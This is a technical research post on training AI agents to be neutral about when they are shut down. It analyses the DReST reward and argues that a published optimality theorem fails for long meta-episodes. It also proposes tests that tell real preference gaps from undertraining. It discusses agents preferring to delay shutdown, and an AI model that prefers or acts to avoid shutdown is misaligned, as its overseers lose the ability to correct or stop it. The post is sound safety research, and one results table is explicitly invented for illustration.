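Here δ is a threshold, the largest difference that the person fails to notice or act on. All the options lie on one scale, but the person can't respond to small differences on it.

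A semiorder can reproduce the three-option pattern that is supposed to reveal a preference gap. Suppose the plain long run has a utility of 1, the short run 1.1 and the improved long run 1.2, and the agent ignores differences smaller than δ = 0.15. The two long runs differ by 0.2, so the agent always takes the improved one. The short run differs from each of them by only 0.1, so the agent picks at random between the short run and either long run. This requires the short run's utility to fall between those of the two long runs, which might happen if the agent slightly favours coins it can collect sooner.

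Thornley and colleagues explicitly state the premise that excludes this case. To distinguish indifference from preference gaps by behaviour, they suppose that indifference is transitive and gaps are not. By that standard, the agent in the example has a gap. This is a reasonable way to classify behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the pattern comes from two separate rankings or from one ranking with a threshold. The distinction matters because better training could shrink the threshold, and the supposed gap with it.

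Philosophers have had much the same argument about whether some values are incomparable. In a common example, a person thinks a career in law is neither better nor worse than one as a clarinettist. A slightly higher salary would improve the law career but still not make it better than the music career. The small-improvement argument applies the reasoning of the sweetening test to this case. On this reasoning, the original careers were not equal, and they are incomparable, at least on the usual three relations of better, worse and equal. In the 1980s, Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. Thornley and colleagues cite him and Ruth Chang for the view that incomplete preferences are sometimes appropriate.

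One objection is that people's judgements may be too coarse for the argument to work. The person may fail to see that the raise has made law the better choice, or may count the careers as equal when they are only close. Chang (2002) replies with the example of comparing the taste of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. People seem to have some authority over which drink tastes better to them, so it is less plausible that they are mistaken about a hidden ranking. A gridworld agent can't give such testimony. We have only its choices and whatever we can learn from its training and internal workings, so we would have to measure its threshold for responding to reward differences.

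### A threshold should affect every comparison

Each mechanism implies a smallest reward difference that the agent responds to reliably. If "reliably" means choosing the better option 95% of the time, this difference is about 24.8/(ηt) in the logit calculation. With η = 0.1, that is 1 after 248 steps and 0.1 after 2,480. With an entropy bonus, the smallest difference is about 2.9τ, or 0.06 when τ is 0.02, however long training continues. With a blurred network, it depends on how steeply the output changes with the value of a coin.

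None of these calculations depends on trajectory length, so an agent that can't respond to a difference of 0.1 between lengths should also fail the positive control at a single length.

The threshold model also limits how large an ignored improvement can be. If the agent picks at random between the short run and each of the two long runs, the short run must be within δ of both, so the long runs can differ by at most 2δ. An experimenter could estimate δ from choices at a single length, then improve the long run by more than twice that amount. An agent with one threshold for everything would then show a preference in at least one of its choices between short and long, whereas a POST agent would show none however large the improvement was.

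Suppose an agent takes the improved long run over the short run 60% of the time, and the short run over the plain long run 60% of the time. Under the entropy-bonus formula, the log-odds add, so the agent should take the improved long run over the plain one about 69% of the time. The logit calculation gives nearly the same figure if all three choices have had equal training. Neither mechanism can easily produce an agent that splits almost evenly between lengths but takes the better coin nearly every time within a length. My semiorder example avoided this problem by using a sharp cut-off, whereas these mechanisms change an agent's probabilities gradually.

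These predictions are weaker if the agent's threshold varies between situations. In many gridworlds the agent commits to a length by walking to the button, several moves before it reaches a coin, while a choice between two nearby coins is rewarded sooner. Training may also give it far more practice at one kind of choice. It could then learn to tell a coin of 1 from a coin of 1.1 at the same length but not at different lengths, because choosing between lengths is harder to learn. A fair comparison would have to match the two kinds of choice on delay, amount of practice and difference in reward.

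Under DReST, the same difference in coin value doesn't always produce the same difference in reward. If coins of 1 and 1.1 are both available at one length and the agent can collect only one of them, the rewards differ by about 0.09 before the discount. If a length has only one coin, raising its value from 1 to 1.1 doesn't increase the agent's reward.

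## What a fully trained agent would do under the reward

Whether a policy is under-optimised depends on which policy maximises its reward. Suppose two agents each take the long run half the time, even after the value of its coin rises from 1 to 1.1. The first agent's reward is the value of the coins it collects, so its best policy takes the long run every time and it has a lot left to learn. The second agent's reward is the same for both runs and lower for repetition, so it may already have the best policy. Since their choices look identical, we need to work out the best policy for an agent's reward before calling that agent undertrained.

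Finding the optimal policy under DReST takes some arithmetic, whereas for an ordinary reward it is obvious. The optimum under DReST depends on how the researchers scale the coins and which rewards each update uses.

### The reward formula

Thornley and colleagues number the mini-episodes within a meta-episode, starting from 1. In mini-episode i, collecting a coin earns:

reward = λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · (c/m)

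- c is the value of the coin.
- m is the most coin value that the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, counting the small discount for delay.
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the main experiment.
- N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the same meta-episode in which the agent chose that length.
- k is the number of lengths available, which is 2 in every case below.

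All other actions earn nothing. The term (i−1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had spread its choices evenly, so the exponent measures how far a length is ahead of that number. With λ = 0.9, the reward is multiplied by 0.9 for a length that is one choice ahead and by 1.11 for a length that is one choice behind. The "discount" can therefore increase the reward. After 63 short runs in a row, a long run would earn 27.6 times the usual amount. Very large rewards make training unstable, so Thornley and colleagues capped rewards at 5 when they compared different values of λ and different meta-episode sizes.

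Raising the value of a length's only coin to 1.1 raises m by the same amount, so c/m is still 1 when the agent collects the coin. The reward therefore gives the agent no incentive to choose that length more often.

The reward also does not determine where in a run the agent randomises. In the "Royal Road" gridworld, the agent has many chances to turn towards the shutdown-delay button or away from it. DReST pushes the overall split between run lengths towards 50/50 without requiring an even choice in any particular cell. The comparison with the optimum should therefore use the probability of each length over the whole run.

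Researchers can calculate m exactly for a small board. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that calculating it will take a very large amount of computation in some environments, and argue that a rough approximation is enough. But an error in m acts like a sweetening. If the coin's value rises to 1.1 and the researchers still divide by 1, the long run yields 10% more reward, so we need to know how a fully trained agent would respond.

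### When one length pays more

Suppose the long run gives x times as much reward as the short run, before the discount for repetition. The agent always collects the best coin at its chosen length. It can't tell one mini-episode from another, so it takes the long run with the same probability p in each of the n mini-episodes.

Each earlier mini-episode multiplies the long run's reward by λ if the agent took the long run, which happens with probability p, and otherwise leaves it alone. The average multiplier is 1 − p(1−λ). After j earlier mini-episodes, the average discount factor for a long run is therefore λ^(−j/2) · (1 − p(1−λ))^j. Adding these up over the meta-episode gives:

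A(p) = Σ λ^(−j/2) · (1 − p(1−λ))^j, for j = 0 to n−1

Averaged over the meta-episode, a long run earns x·A(p)/n and a short run earns A(1−p)/n. Thornley and colleagues don't give this calculation or the predictions that follow from it, but both come directly from their formula.

Suppose that each REINFORCE update credits a choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode. Then p rises while long runs pay more than short ones and falls while they pay less, and it settles where the two are equal:

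x·A(p) = A(1−p)

Taking the long run more often lowers A(p) and raises A(1−p), so there is at most one such point and the policy returns to it after a disturbance. With λ = 0.9 and n = 64, the solutions are:

| Value ratio x | Probability of the long run | NEUTRALITY |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.514 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.603 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.845 | 0.622 |
| 28 or more | 1.000 | 0.000 |

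So even without the division by m, a fully trained DReST agent would take the sweetened run only 51.4% of the time, while an agent with an ordinary reward should take it every time. If the DReST agent split 50/50, its policy would be 1.4 percentage points from its target.

That shift would be hard to see. In the main tabular experiment, where both lengths earned the same reward, the trained agents typically ended about four points away from an even split. The effect of the sweetening would be indistinguishable from the differences between agents, and measuring it in a language model would take thousands of sampled answers.

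The last row of the table follows from a limit on the bonus. The bonus for a neglected length is at most λ^(−(n−1)/2), which is 27.6 here. If the other length's reward is more than 27.6 times as large, no bonus can make up the difference, and the agent should always take the run with the higher reward. Lowering λ to 0.8 raises this limit to more than 1,100.

### The lopsided-reward experiment

Thornley and colleagues tested agents without the division by m, because they expected critics to object that nobody will know the right m for a complicated task. They used a board on which one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth x. They drew values of x log-uniformly from 0.01 to 100 and trained ten DReST agents and ten default agents at each value. Training lasted 512 meta-episodes with λ = 0.9 and no discount for delay. USEFULNESS approached 1 for every agent, so the agents had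 learned to collect the coins.

The DReST agents scored above 0.5 on NEUTRALITY at every value of x from 0.1 to 10. This is consistent with the calculation, which predicts 0.62 at both ends of that range and higher scores in between if the meta-episodes again had 64 runs. Thornley and colleagues conclude that training only needs to equalise the lengths approximately. This seems right, since the agents still choose with substantial randomness under a tenfold mismatch.

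The result is much less informative about small sweetenings. An agent scores above 0.5 on NEUTRALITY as long as it takes each length at least 11% of the time, so agents could respond to x in many different ways and still pass. The choice probabilities would be a stronger test. At x = 10, a fully trained agent should take the sweetened run about 85% of the time, and an agent that split its choices evenly would clearly be under-optimised. At x = 1.1, a fully trained agent should split its choices almost evenly, so the small sweetening is a poor test of training under DReST, although it is a strict one under an ordinary reward.

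Imperfect skill has the same effect as a mismatch in coin values. If an agent collects everything available on short runs but only two thirds of what is available on long runs, then x is effectively about 0.67, even when the researchers divide by the correct m. The formula predicts that this agent will take the long run about 44% of the time and score 0.99 on NEUTRALITY. This may explain why the agents in "Hidden Treasure" chose between lengths almost evenly even though they never learned to reach the best coin on the long run. With λ = 0.9 and 64 runs, the incentive to vary run length is strong enough to keep NEUTRALITY high despite a large failure to learn.

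### Checking the optimality theorem

The calculation so far assumes that each choice is credited only with its own reward. Thornley and colleagues' main theoretical result, Theorem 5.1, concerns the total return over a meta-episode, which also includes the effect of each choice on later rewards. They prove that, for every meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, any policy that maximises expected return under DReST is maximally USEFUL and maximally NEUTRAL. The version they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025 contains the same theorem.

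The claim about USEFULNESS holds because the discount factor is always positive. Collecting more coins at any length therefore raises the return, whatever the split between lengths.

The claim about NEUTRALITY does not hold in general. In the notation above, the expected return over a meta-episode is:

J(p) = p·x·A(p) + (1−p)·A(1−p)

Dividing by m sets x to 1. With two mini-episodes, J is highest at p = 0.5, consistent with the theorem. With the main experiment's settings of λ = 0.9 and 64 mini-episodes, J(0.5) is about 66.9 and J(0.3) is about 67.6, so a policy that takes the long run 30% of the time earns more than an even split. The best values of p are about 0.32 and 0.68, where NEUTRALITY is 0.90. The gain over an even split is only about 1%, but it contradicts the theorem.

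The reason is that an uneven history raises later rewards. If the first two runs were both short, the reward for a third short run would be multiplied by 0.9 and the reward for a long run by 1.11, an average of about 1.006. If the first two runs had been one short and one long, both multipliers would be 1. A policy that mostly chooses one length lets the bonus for the other build up, then occasionally chooses the other to collect it. Over a few runs, the gain is smaller than the reward lost by repeating a length, but the bonus grows exponentially as the meta-episode gets longer.

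One step of the proof does not account for this effect. The proof starts with a policy that favours one length and evens out its choice in the last mini-episode, then in the last two, and so on. Each change is supposed to raise the return. Evening out a choice does raise the expected reward in that mini-episode, but the proof also requires that the change never lower later rewards. This is stated as an inequality in the appendix, and the example of the two short runs shows why it is false.

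With λ = 0.9, the even split is the best policy only for meta-episodes of up to 58 runs. The main experiment slightly exceeds that limit, so the theorem's conclusion does not hold for it. The conclusion does hold for the gridworld experiments of Cullen and colleagues, which used 32 runs with the same λ. It does not hold for their original language-model experiment, which used 32 runs with λ = 0.8.

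The choice between the two ways of assigning credit matters even more when the reward for one length is 10% higher. With λ = 0.9, training would favour choosing the long run with the probability shown in the table.

| Runs per meta-episode | Own reward only, x = 1 | Own reward only, x = 1.1 | Whole meta-episode, x = 1 | Whole meta-episode, x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
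| 32 | 0.50 | 0.529 | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.514 | 0.32 or 0.68 | 0.30 |

With two runs per meta-episode, a fully trained agent should respond strongly to the 1.1 coin under either rule, so an agent's failure to respond would be good evidence of limited optimization. With 32 runs, a fully trained agent should barely respond. With 64 runs and credit for the whole meta-episode, it should choose the 1.1 coin less often than the other coin, because the less frequent choice earns larger bonuses, and a bonus is worth more when it multiplies the more valuable coin. An experimenter who saw this might suspect a bug even though the agent had found the best policy.

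### Which rewards the updates use

Textbook REINFORCE credits an action with all the reward that follows it in the same episode, so what a fully trained agent would do depends on what counts as an episode. Thornley and colleagues remark that a meta-episode is closer than a mini-episode to the usual meaning of "episode", which suggests that an action is also credited with reward from later mini-episodes in the same meta-episode. Elsewhere they describe the return in each mini-episode as training the agent both to vary its lengths and to collect coins, which suggests that credit stops at the end of the mini-episode. They call the algorithm a tabular version of REINFORCE but don't specify which rewards enter each update.

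The DReST agents in the main experiment averaged more than 0.99 on NEUTRALITY. This fits the narrower rule better, because the target is 1 if each choice is credited only with its own reward. The target falls to about 0.90 if each choice is also credited with reward from the rest of the meta-episode, and ten agents would be unlikely to end up so far above that.

The lopsided-reward experiment supports the same conclusion. Thornley and colleagues suggest lowering λ to widen the range of coin values over which agents stay fairly neutral. That advice makes sense under the narrower rule, where a large enough mismatch makes the agent stop choosing at random. If updates used the whole return, the best policy at x = 10 or even x = 100 would take the higher-reward run about a quarter of the time and score about 0.8 on NEUTRALITY, so there would be little need to widen the range.

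This evidence is indirect. An even split loses only about 1% of the total return, and agents might stay near it because the incentive to leave is weak. Checking the update in the code would settle the question. So would training one group of agents under each rule, since the predicted scores of 1 and 0.90 are easy to tell apart on a small board.

What a fully trained agent would do is clearer in the language-model experiments. In the April 2026 version, Cullen and colleagues gave the model the same prompt 32 times per meta-episode and updated its parameters eight times, using four answers each time. An update could not take account of rewards for answers the model had not yet written. In the October version, they generated all 32 answers in parallel, so there is no natural order for counting earlier choices. They therefore averaged each answer's DReST reward over every possible order, so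 that it depends only on how many answers chose each length. Both versions use REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. With the division by m, the even split is the natural target for this kind of training, whether or not it maximises the total return.

### When limited optimization looks like a preference

When the best policy is an even split, an undertrained agent can choose one length too often. Thornley and colleagues varied λ and the meta-episode size, and found that NEUTRALITY was low at high λ and in short meta-episodes. With two equally rewarded lengths, the even split is still the best policy at λ = 0.99 and eight runs. The reward therefore still favoured random choice in that setting, and the agents that settled on one length had fallen short of the best policy.

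The largest possible bonus helps explain why. At λ = 0.99 with eight runs, a neglected length can earn at most 3.6% extra. An agent that is still learning might collect 95% of the available coins on long runs and 90% on short runs, so long runs would earn about 5.6% more. The bonus can't offset that difference, so training pushes the agent towards choosing the long run every time. The agent then gets little practice at short runs and may never close the gap. At λ = 0.9 with 64 runs, the same difference in skill would shift the split by less than one percentage point.

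These experiments are still evidence against leftover randomness as the cause of the even splits, but they show that a firm choice of length does not prove that training succeeded.

The October language-model results from Cullen and colleagues look similar. All four models had the same target, an even split, which would average about 0.90 on the eight-answer estimate of NEUTRALITY. Their scores were:

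| Model | Before training | After DReST training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.079 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.231 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.027 | 0.759 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.118 | 0.648 |

Every model began with a fairly firm preference about when to shut down, and training made its choices more random. gpt-oss-20b came close to the target after one pass through 2,048 prompts, while Granite was still well short. If limited optimization explains Granite's remaining preference, further DReST training should make its choices more random. Under an ordinary reward that favours one length, further training should make choices less random, so a researcher needs to know which change to expect before continuing training.

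## Whether the insensitivity shrinks with more training

A training-budget sweep, which repeats an experiment with increasing amounts of training, is more informative than training one flat agent for longer. The longer run gives a single comparison, and a null result may only mean that the extra training was too short. With a sweep, the researcher can check whether agents respond more strongly to a sweetening as training increases. If the agents were undertrained, their response should grow at a rate the researcher can predict in advance.

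### How to run a sweep

Take a board with a coin worth 1 on the short run and a slightly better coin on the long run. A researcher could run a sweep on it in five steps:

1. Keep the board, the algorithm and the agent's observations the same throughout.
2. Choose sweetenings that span two orders of magnitude, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and include a version with no sweetening.
3. Choose training budgets that double each time. Six doublings from 32,768 runs give 2,097,152, a range that includes the 131,072 runs of the main tabular experiment.
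4. For every combination of size and budget, train ten agents from different random seeds with the ordinary reward and ten with DReST.
5. For each agent, record the log-odds of choosing the sweetened run and plot them against the size of the sweetening, with one curve per budget.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing the sweetened run divided by the probability of choosing the other run. They are 0 for an even split and 2.94 for a 95% chance of choosing the sweetened run. Agents may favor one length for reasons unrelated to the sweetening, so the researcher should subtract the average log-odds of the agents trained without it.

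The agents trained with the ordinary reward are a positive control for the training. If their response is still flat at some size and budget, we can learn very little from a flat response in the DReST agents.

### What each explanation predicts

With an ordinary reward and a learning rate of 0.1, the earlier logit calculation predicts these log-odds:

| Updates | Sweetening of 0.01 | Sweetening of 0.1 | Sweetening of 1 |
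|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 2.95 |
| 2,500 | 0.61 | 2.95 | 5.48 |
| 25,000 | 2.95 | 5.48 | 7.82 |

The same values recur along the diagonals because only the product of sweetening size and number of updates matters. If the researcher plots log-odds against that product, the curves for different sweetenings should coincide, which indicates undertraining.

The predicted log-odds also never level off. While they are small, doubling the training roughly doubles them, and later each doubling adds about 0.7. This late progress is hard to see in probabilities, because the last two values in the right-hand column correspond to 99.6% and 99.96%, which would look like a plateau on most graphs.

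A preference gap produced by DReST should look different. If the reward divides each coin by the most the agent could collect at that length, the log-odds should stay at 0 for every coin size and training budget. Without that division, they should rise and level off at the computed optimum, which is about 0.06 for a coin worth 1.1 and meta-episodes of 64 runs.

The DReST agents should also reach 0.06 early. In the same idealised calculation, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a coin worth 1.1, they are almost there after ten meta-episodes, or 640 runs. Agents with the ordinary reward would be at about 0.16 by then and would continue to 2.94 after about 24,800 runs.

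These budgets are only a rough guide, since real agents can learn much more slowly. In the main tabular experiment, the learning rates add up to roughly 5,000 over a full training run. At that total, the formula predicts that the default agents would take the better length more than 99.9% of the time, but they did so only about 97% of the time. If learning slows by the same factor for every size of sweetening, the curves will still coincide, so the researcher should test for that pattern rather than the exact numbers.

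Noise is a bigger problem for the signature. In Lattimore's model of a choice between two options, a smaller reward difference shrinks the average update but not its random part. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average response exceeds the spread between agents only after about 4/d² updates, where d is the size of the sweetening. That is about 400 updates for a sweetening of 0.1 and 40,000 for one of 0.01.

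Pooled results can therefore be misleading. After 2,500 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, agents with a sweetening of 0.01 would have average log-odds of about 0.6 and a spread of about 2. Some would strongly favour the sweetened run and others the worse one. Their combined choices might look fairly even although few agents choose evenly, so the researcher should plot each agent separately.

Lowering the learning rate reduces this scatter. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a performance guarantee for any number of options, provided the learning rate shrinks with the square of the smallest difference in reward. Making the sweetening ten times smaller may therefore require a learning rate a hundred times smaller. A researcher who changes the learning rate between sweetening sizes should plot log-odds against the product of sweetening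 size, number of updates and learning rate.

Raising the learning rate is a poor substitute for more updates. *Small steps no more* (2025) compares several learning rates on a problem with four options. It reports that with a large rate, the policy can quickly put most of its probability on one option, after which the gradient is small and progress slows.

The signature also depends on the optimiser. Cullen and colleagues trained their PPO agents with Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If the sweetening were all that remained to learn, an agent might learn a small one about as fast as a large one. On a varied set of boards, other rewards would probably dominate that estimate, and learning time would depend on the sweetening's size as usual. The learning curves of the agents with the ordinary reward can settle this, because they show how learning time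 depends on size for the algorithm in use.

### What can spoil a sweep

Extra runs change the policy little if the learning rate has already fallen close to zero. In the main experiment of Thornley and colleagues, the rate reached 0.01 halfway through training. If it then stayed there, the second half contributed only about 12% of the learning rate summed over all updates. Another 131,072 runs at that rate would double the length of training but raise the sum by only 24%. In the lopsided-reward experiment, the rate fell to 0.003, and the second half contributed about 5% of the sum.

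A researcher who extended these runs might see a flat curve and wrongly conclude that training was complete. One remedy is to keep the learning rate constant. This also takes less computation, because the researcher can train one agent and save its policy at each doubling of the training budget. Another is to train new agents for each budget and spread the learning-rate decay over the whole run.

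Exploration can artificially limit the measured log-odds. If an agent chooses between two runs at random 10% of the time, it will take the worse run 5% of the time even after perfect training, so its log-odds of taking the better run will level off at 2.94 whatever the size of the sweetening. The researcher can avoid this by measuring the policy with exploration turned off.

An entropy bonus also creates a ceiling, which is higher for larger sweetenings. Halving the bonus should double that ceiling, measured in log-odds. If the ceiling comes from DReST instead, halving the bonus should hardly move it, provided the bonus is weak compared with the incentive to vary run length.

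An agent that overfits may keep improving on its training boards while its choices on new ones get worse. Performance on the training boards is therefore the better test of whether optimization is complete, since performance on new boards also depends on how well the agent generalizes.

### Telling a plateau from slow progress

Some agents show little improvement for a long time and then improve suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on programming puzzles it could not solve even in 128 attempts. They first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then climbed to nearly 100%. A researcher who stopped training 400 steps after the switch would have concluded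 that the model couldn't learn the task.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such jumps. When training mixes easy and hard tasks, practice on the easy tasks keeps improving the model's internal features after rewards on those tasks have stopped rising. The better features improve performance on harder tasks only after a long delay. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside reinforcement learning, in networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock). The networks' hidden features and their accuracy on new examples can improve while the training loss stays almost flat.

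These delays are less likely in a simple sweetening test. Sun and colleagues' model rarely earned any reward, whereas an agent that chooses each run half the time collects each coin often. Its log-odds should begin to move immediately, if only slightly. A neural network might still show a delay if it first had to develop a feature that separates a coin of 1 from a coin of 1.1. If the curve is flat, a network should therefore get more extra training than a tabular policy.

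Researchers who train language models have a more systematic way to look for plateaus. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve to performance as training continues:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the starting performance and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply performance rises. The curve separates a method's ceiling from how quickly the method reaches it.

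Researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run for a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours to check the curve's forecast. The later results stayed close to the forecast. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested an error of about ±0.02 in the curve's ceiling.

That is impressive precision for a pass rate but would be too coarse for a small sweetening, which hardly changes the average reward. The researcher should use the same method to forecast the log-odds instead.

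Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that a plateau can be hard to identify early. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, each for 200 steps. They then fitted two kinds of curve to the results, one that levels off and one that keeps rising by the same amount each time computation doubles. Both kinds fitted very well, with an average R² above 0.99.

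The two curves' forecasts diverged only when Cheng and colleagues continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the rising curve, while the other model levelled off. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that both curves closely approximate the same learning process over a limited range. A good fit is therefore not evidence of a plateau unless the researcher also tests the curve's forecast.

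A sweetening sweep has an advantage here because the undertraining explanation implies a definite prediction. Suppose an agent with the ordinary reward takes the sweetened run 51.5% of the time. If the logit calculation describes its learning, four more doublings of training should raise that to about 72%.

Even a real plateau may come from the training method rather than the reward. Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Training with larger batches was slower at first but reached a higher ceiling. If a sweep levels off below the computed optimum, the researcher should repeat it with a larger network, larger batches or higher precision. If the plateau moves, it reflected a form of limited optimization that more updates alone would not have fixed.

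### Showing that a response is flat

If an agent takes the sweetened run 55 times in 100, the result does not differ significantly from an even split. But the 95% confidence interval for its true probability of taking that run is about 45% to 65%, so the agent may well respond substantially to the extra reward. Small samples often give non-significant results even when an effect exists.

Showing that a response is flat requires an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin before the experiment, such as 0.49 to 0.51, and concludes that the response is flat only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. If the computed optimum is 0.514, the margin should be centred on that value.

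Small differences in choice probability take many samples to measure. Distinguishing a probability of 0.514 from 0.5 takes about 10,000 sampled choices, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Comparing an agent trained with the sweetening to one trained without it takes about 20,000 choices from each, because both probabilities are uncertain. Showing that an agent's probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51 takes about 21,000 choices if the true value is exactly 0.5.

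In their original language-model experiment, Cullen and colleagues tested a trained Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 written scenarios in which pressing the button led to a longer run and a better coin. The model pressed the button in 436. That rate differs significantly from half, but it also passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.4 to 0.6. Whether we should call the model neutral therefore depends on how large a departure from half matters for shutdown.

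The better coin in those scenarios was worth between 2% and 83% more than the other. Grouping the model's choices by the size of that difference would show roughly how its response varies with sweetening, but only for one training budget.

Reading probabilities directly avoids sampling error. On a small board, the researcher can calculate them from the policy. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Cullen and colleagues read the probability that the model gave to each labelled option. After DReST training, the average probability of choosing the long run was 0.487 for Qwen and 0.502 for Llama. Sampling would need thousands of answers to distinguish Qwen's 0.487 from 0.5. Reading probabilities is harder when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the answer then depends on that reasoning.

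Agents differ from one another even when their choice probabilities are computed exactly. If they vary as much as in the main tabular experiment, it would take about 75 agents to detect a true average of 0.514, and ten agents would reliably reveal only a shift of about four percentage points or more. Sampling more choices from a single agent can't show what the training method usually produces.

A long sweep can rule out ordinary undertraining without such precision. If four doublings of training should have moved an agent from 51.5% to 72%, about 40 sampled choices are enough to tell 72% from an even split. Training longer can therefore take far fewer resources than measuring more precisely.

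### Agents trained for 20 and 100 million steps

The closest published evidence comes from Cullen and colleagues' gridworld agents. They reported results after 20 million timesteps in one experiment and after 100 million in another, using the same 976 training boards and the same settings. The scores for agents trained with DReST were:

| | PPO, 20 million | PPO, 100 million | A2C, 20 million | A2C, 100 million |
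|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEFULNESS, training boards | 0.771 | 0.886 | 0.813 | 0.921 |
| NEUTRALITY, training boards | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.741 | 0.839 |
| USEFULNESS, new boards | 0.739 | 0.742 | 0.692 | 0.742 |
| NEUTRALITY, new boards | 0.805 | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

On the training boards, both scores rose for both algorithms, as the agents got better at collecting coins and chose more evenly between lengths. If the reward had favoured one length and the randomness were only left over from early training, five times as much training should have reduced it. The result supports the view that DReST produces the random choice, and suggests that the agents were still learning at 20 million steps.

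The PPO agents' NEUTRALITY on new boards fell from 0.805 to 0.747, which would correspond to a change from about 75/25 to 79/21 if every board had the same split. Overfitting is a plausible cause, because their USEFULNESS rose by 0.115 on the training boards but hardly changed on new ones. A researcher who looked only at the new boards might have thought further training was uncovering a hidden preference. The A2C agents' NEUTRALITY on new boards rose slightly, but by little more than the variation between seeds.

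Cullen and colleagues compare only two training budgets, 20 million and 100 million steps, and report no spread for the results at 20 million. At 100 million, the standard deviations across five seeds were between 0.001 and 0.013, much smaller than the changes on the training boards. They also chose the PPO settings by performance at 20 million steps, which may have favoured the shorter runs.

A more serious limitation is that these scores can't show how agents respond to small differences in reward. NEUTRALITY is the same whether an agent chooses the higher-reward length 60% of the time or the lower-reward length 60% of the time, and the averages combine boards with very different coins. If learning time is inversely proportional to the size of a difference, five times as much training should let an agent learn differences a fifth as large, but neither score measures whether it does.

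The lopsided-reward experiment by Thornley and colleagues has the opposite limitation, because it varied the size of the difference but kept the training budget at 512 meta-episodes. It could be repeated with 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 meta-episodes, with the learning-rate decay stretched to match. As training increases, the default agents should switch more sharply from one length to the other around equal coin values, while the DReST agents should stay on the gentler curve expected from their reward.

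Cullen and colleagues' networks can see the coin values, so a researcher could train one network on boards with many sizes of sweetening and test it on all of them, instead of training separate agents for each size. This could make a sweep more efficient, and it would also show how a single agent behaves across the whole range. Training for 100 million steps took between 8 and 27 hours on a laptop. At that speed, training five agents for 320 million steps each and saving their policies at 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 million steps would take between 5 and 18 days for each reward function.

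## Whether the agent responds to equal differences within one trajectory length

The same-length positive control can use an agent that has already finished training, whereas a training-budget sweep takes many agents and days of computation. If the agent reliably takes the better of two coins at one length but ignores an equal difference between lengths, it doesn't generally fail to tell the coins apart. If it ignores the difference in both cases, the sweetening test is uninformative, because the agent would have ignored the sweetening whatever its preferences about length.

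### Four choices between coins of 1 and 1.1

Suppose a single agent has trained on many boards and can see coin values. The researcher tests it on four kinds of board, each with one coin worth 1 and one worth 1.1. The table gives invented results for an agent trained with DReST.

| Where the coins are | Takes the 1.1 coin | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both on short runs | 96% | 3.18 |
| Both on long runs | 95% | 2.94 |
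| 1.1 on the long run, 1 on the short run | 58% | 0.32 |
| 1.1 on the short run, 1 on the long run | 44% | −0.24 |

The seemingly weak response to the sweetening in the third row is mostly a mild bias towards long runs, since the agent also takes the long run 56% of the time when the better coin is on the short run. Averaging the last two log-odds cancels that bias and leaves 0.04, compared with an average of 3.06 within a length. The agent responds to the same difference about 75 times as strongly when length is fixed.

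The same-length part of this test needs few samples. If the agent takes the better coin in 29 choices out of 29, the researcher can be 95% confident that its true rate is above 90%. If an agent seems to respond to reward differences between trajectories of different lengths but not between trajectories of the same length, the researcher should suspect a length bias, which the fourth kind of board would reveal.

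### Matching the two comparisons

The control is fair only if the same-length choice is about as hard to learn as the choice between lengths. The difficulty depends on the size of the reward difference, how visible that difference is, how many steps the agent takes to make the choice, and how often it practised the choice in training.

Discounting can change the difference in reward when one coin takes longer to reach. Cullen and colleagues trained their gridworld agents with a discount of 0.99 per timestep. A coin worth 1.1 that takes ten extra steps to reach is worth 0.995 at the start, less than a coin worth 1 that takes no extra steps. Even three extra steps reduce the advantage from 0.1 to about 0.07. Long runs often require a detour to the button, so the researcher should place both coins the same number of steps from the start.

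DReST's scaling also changes the size of the reward difference. In the language-model prompt where an early shutdown allows an analysis scoring 5 or 3 and a late one allows 9 or 7, the weaker analysis is two points worse in both cases. But DReST divides each score by the best score at that length, so the weaker analysis loses 0.4 of reward at the early shutdown and only 0.22 at the late one. The 5 and the 9 earn the same reward before the discount for repetition. DReST is designed to remove the difference between lengths, so a researcher can't fully match the rewards in a DReST agent. The researcher can match the coin values that the agent sees, and can match the rewards in agents with an ordinary reward.

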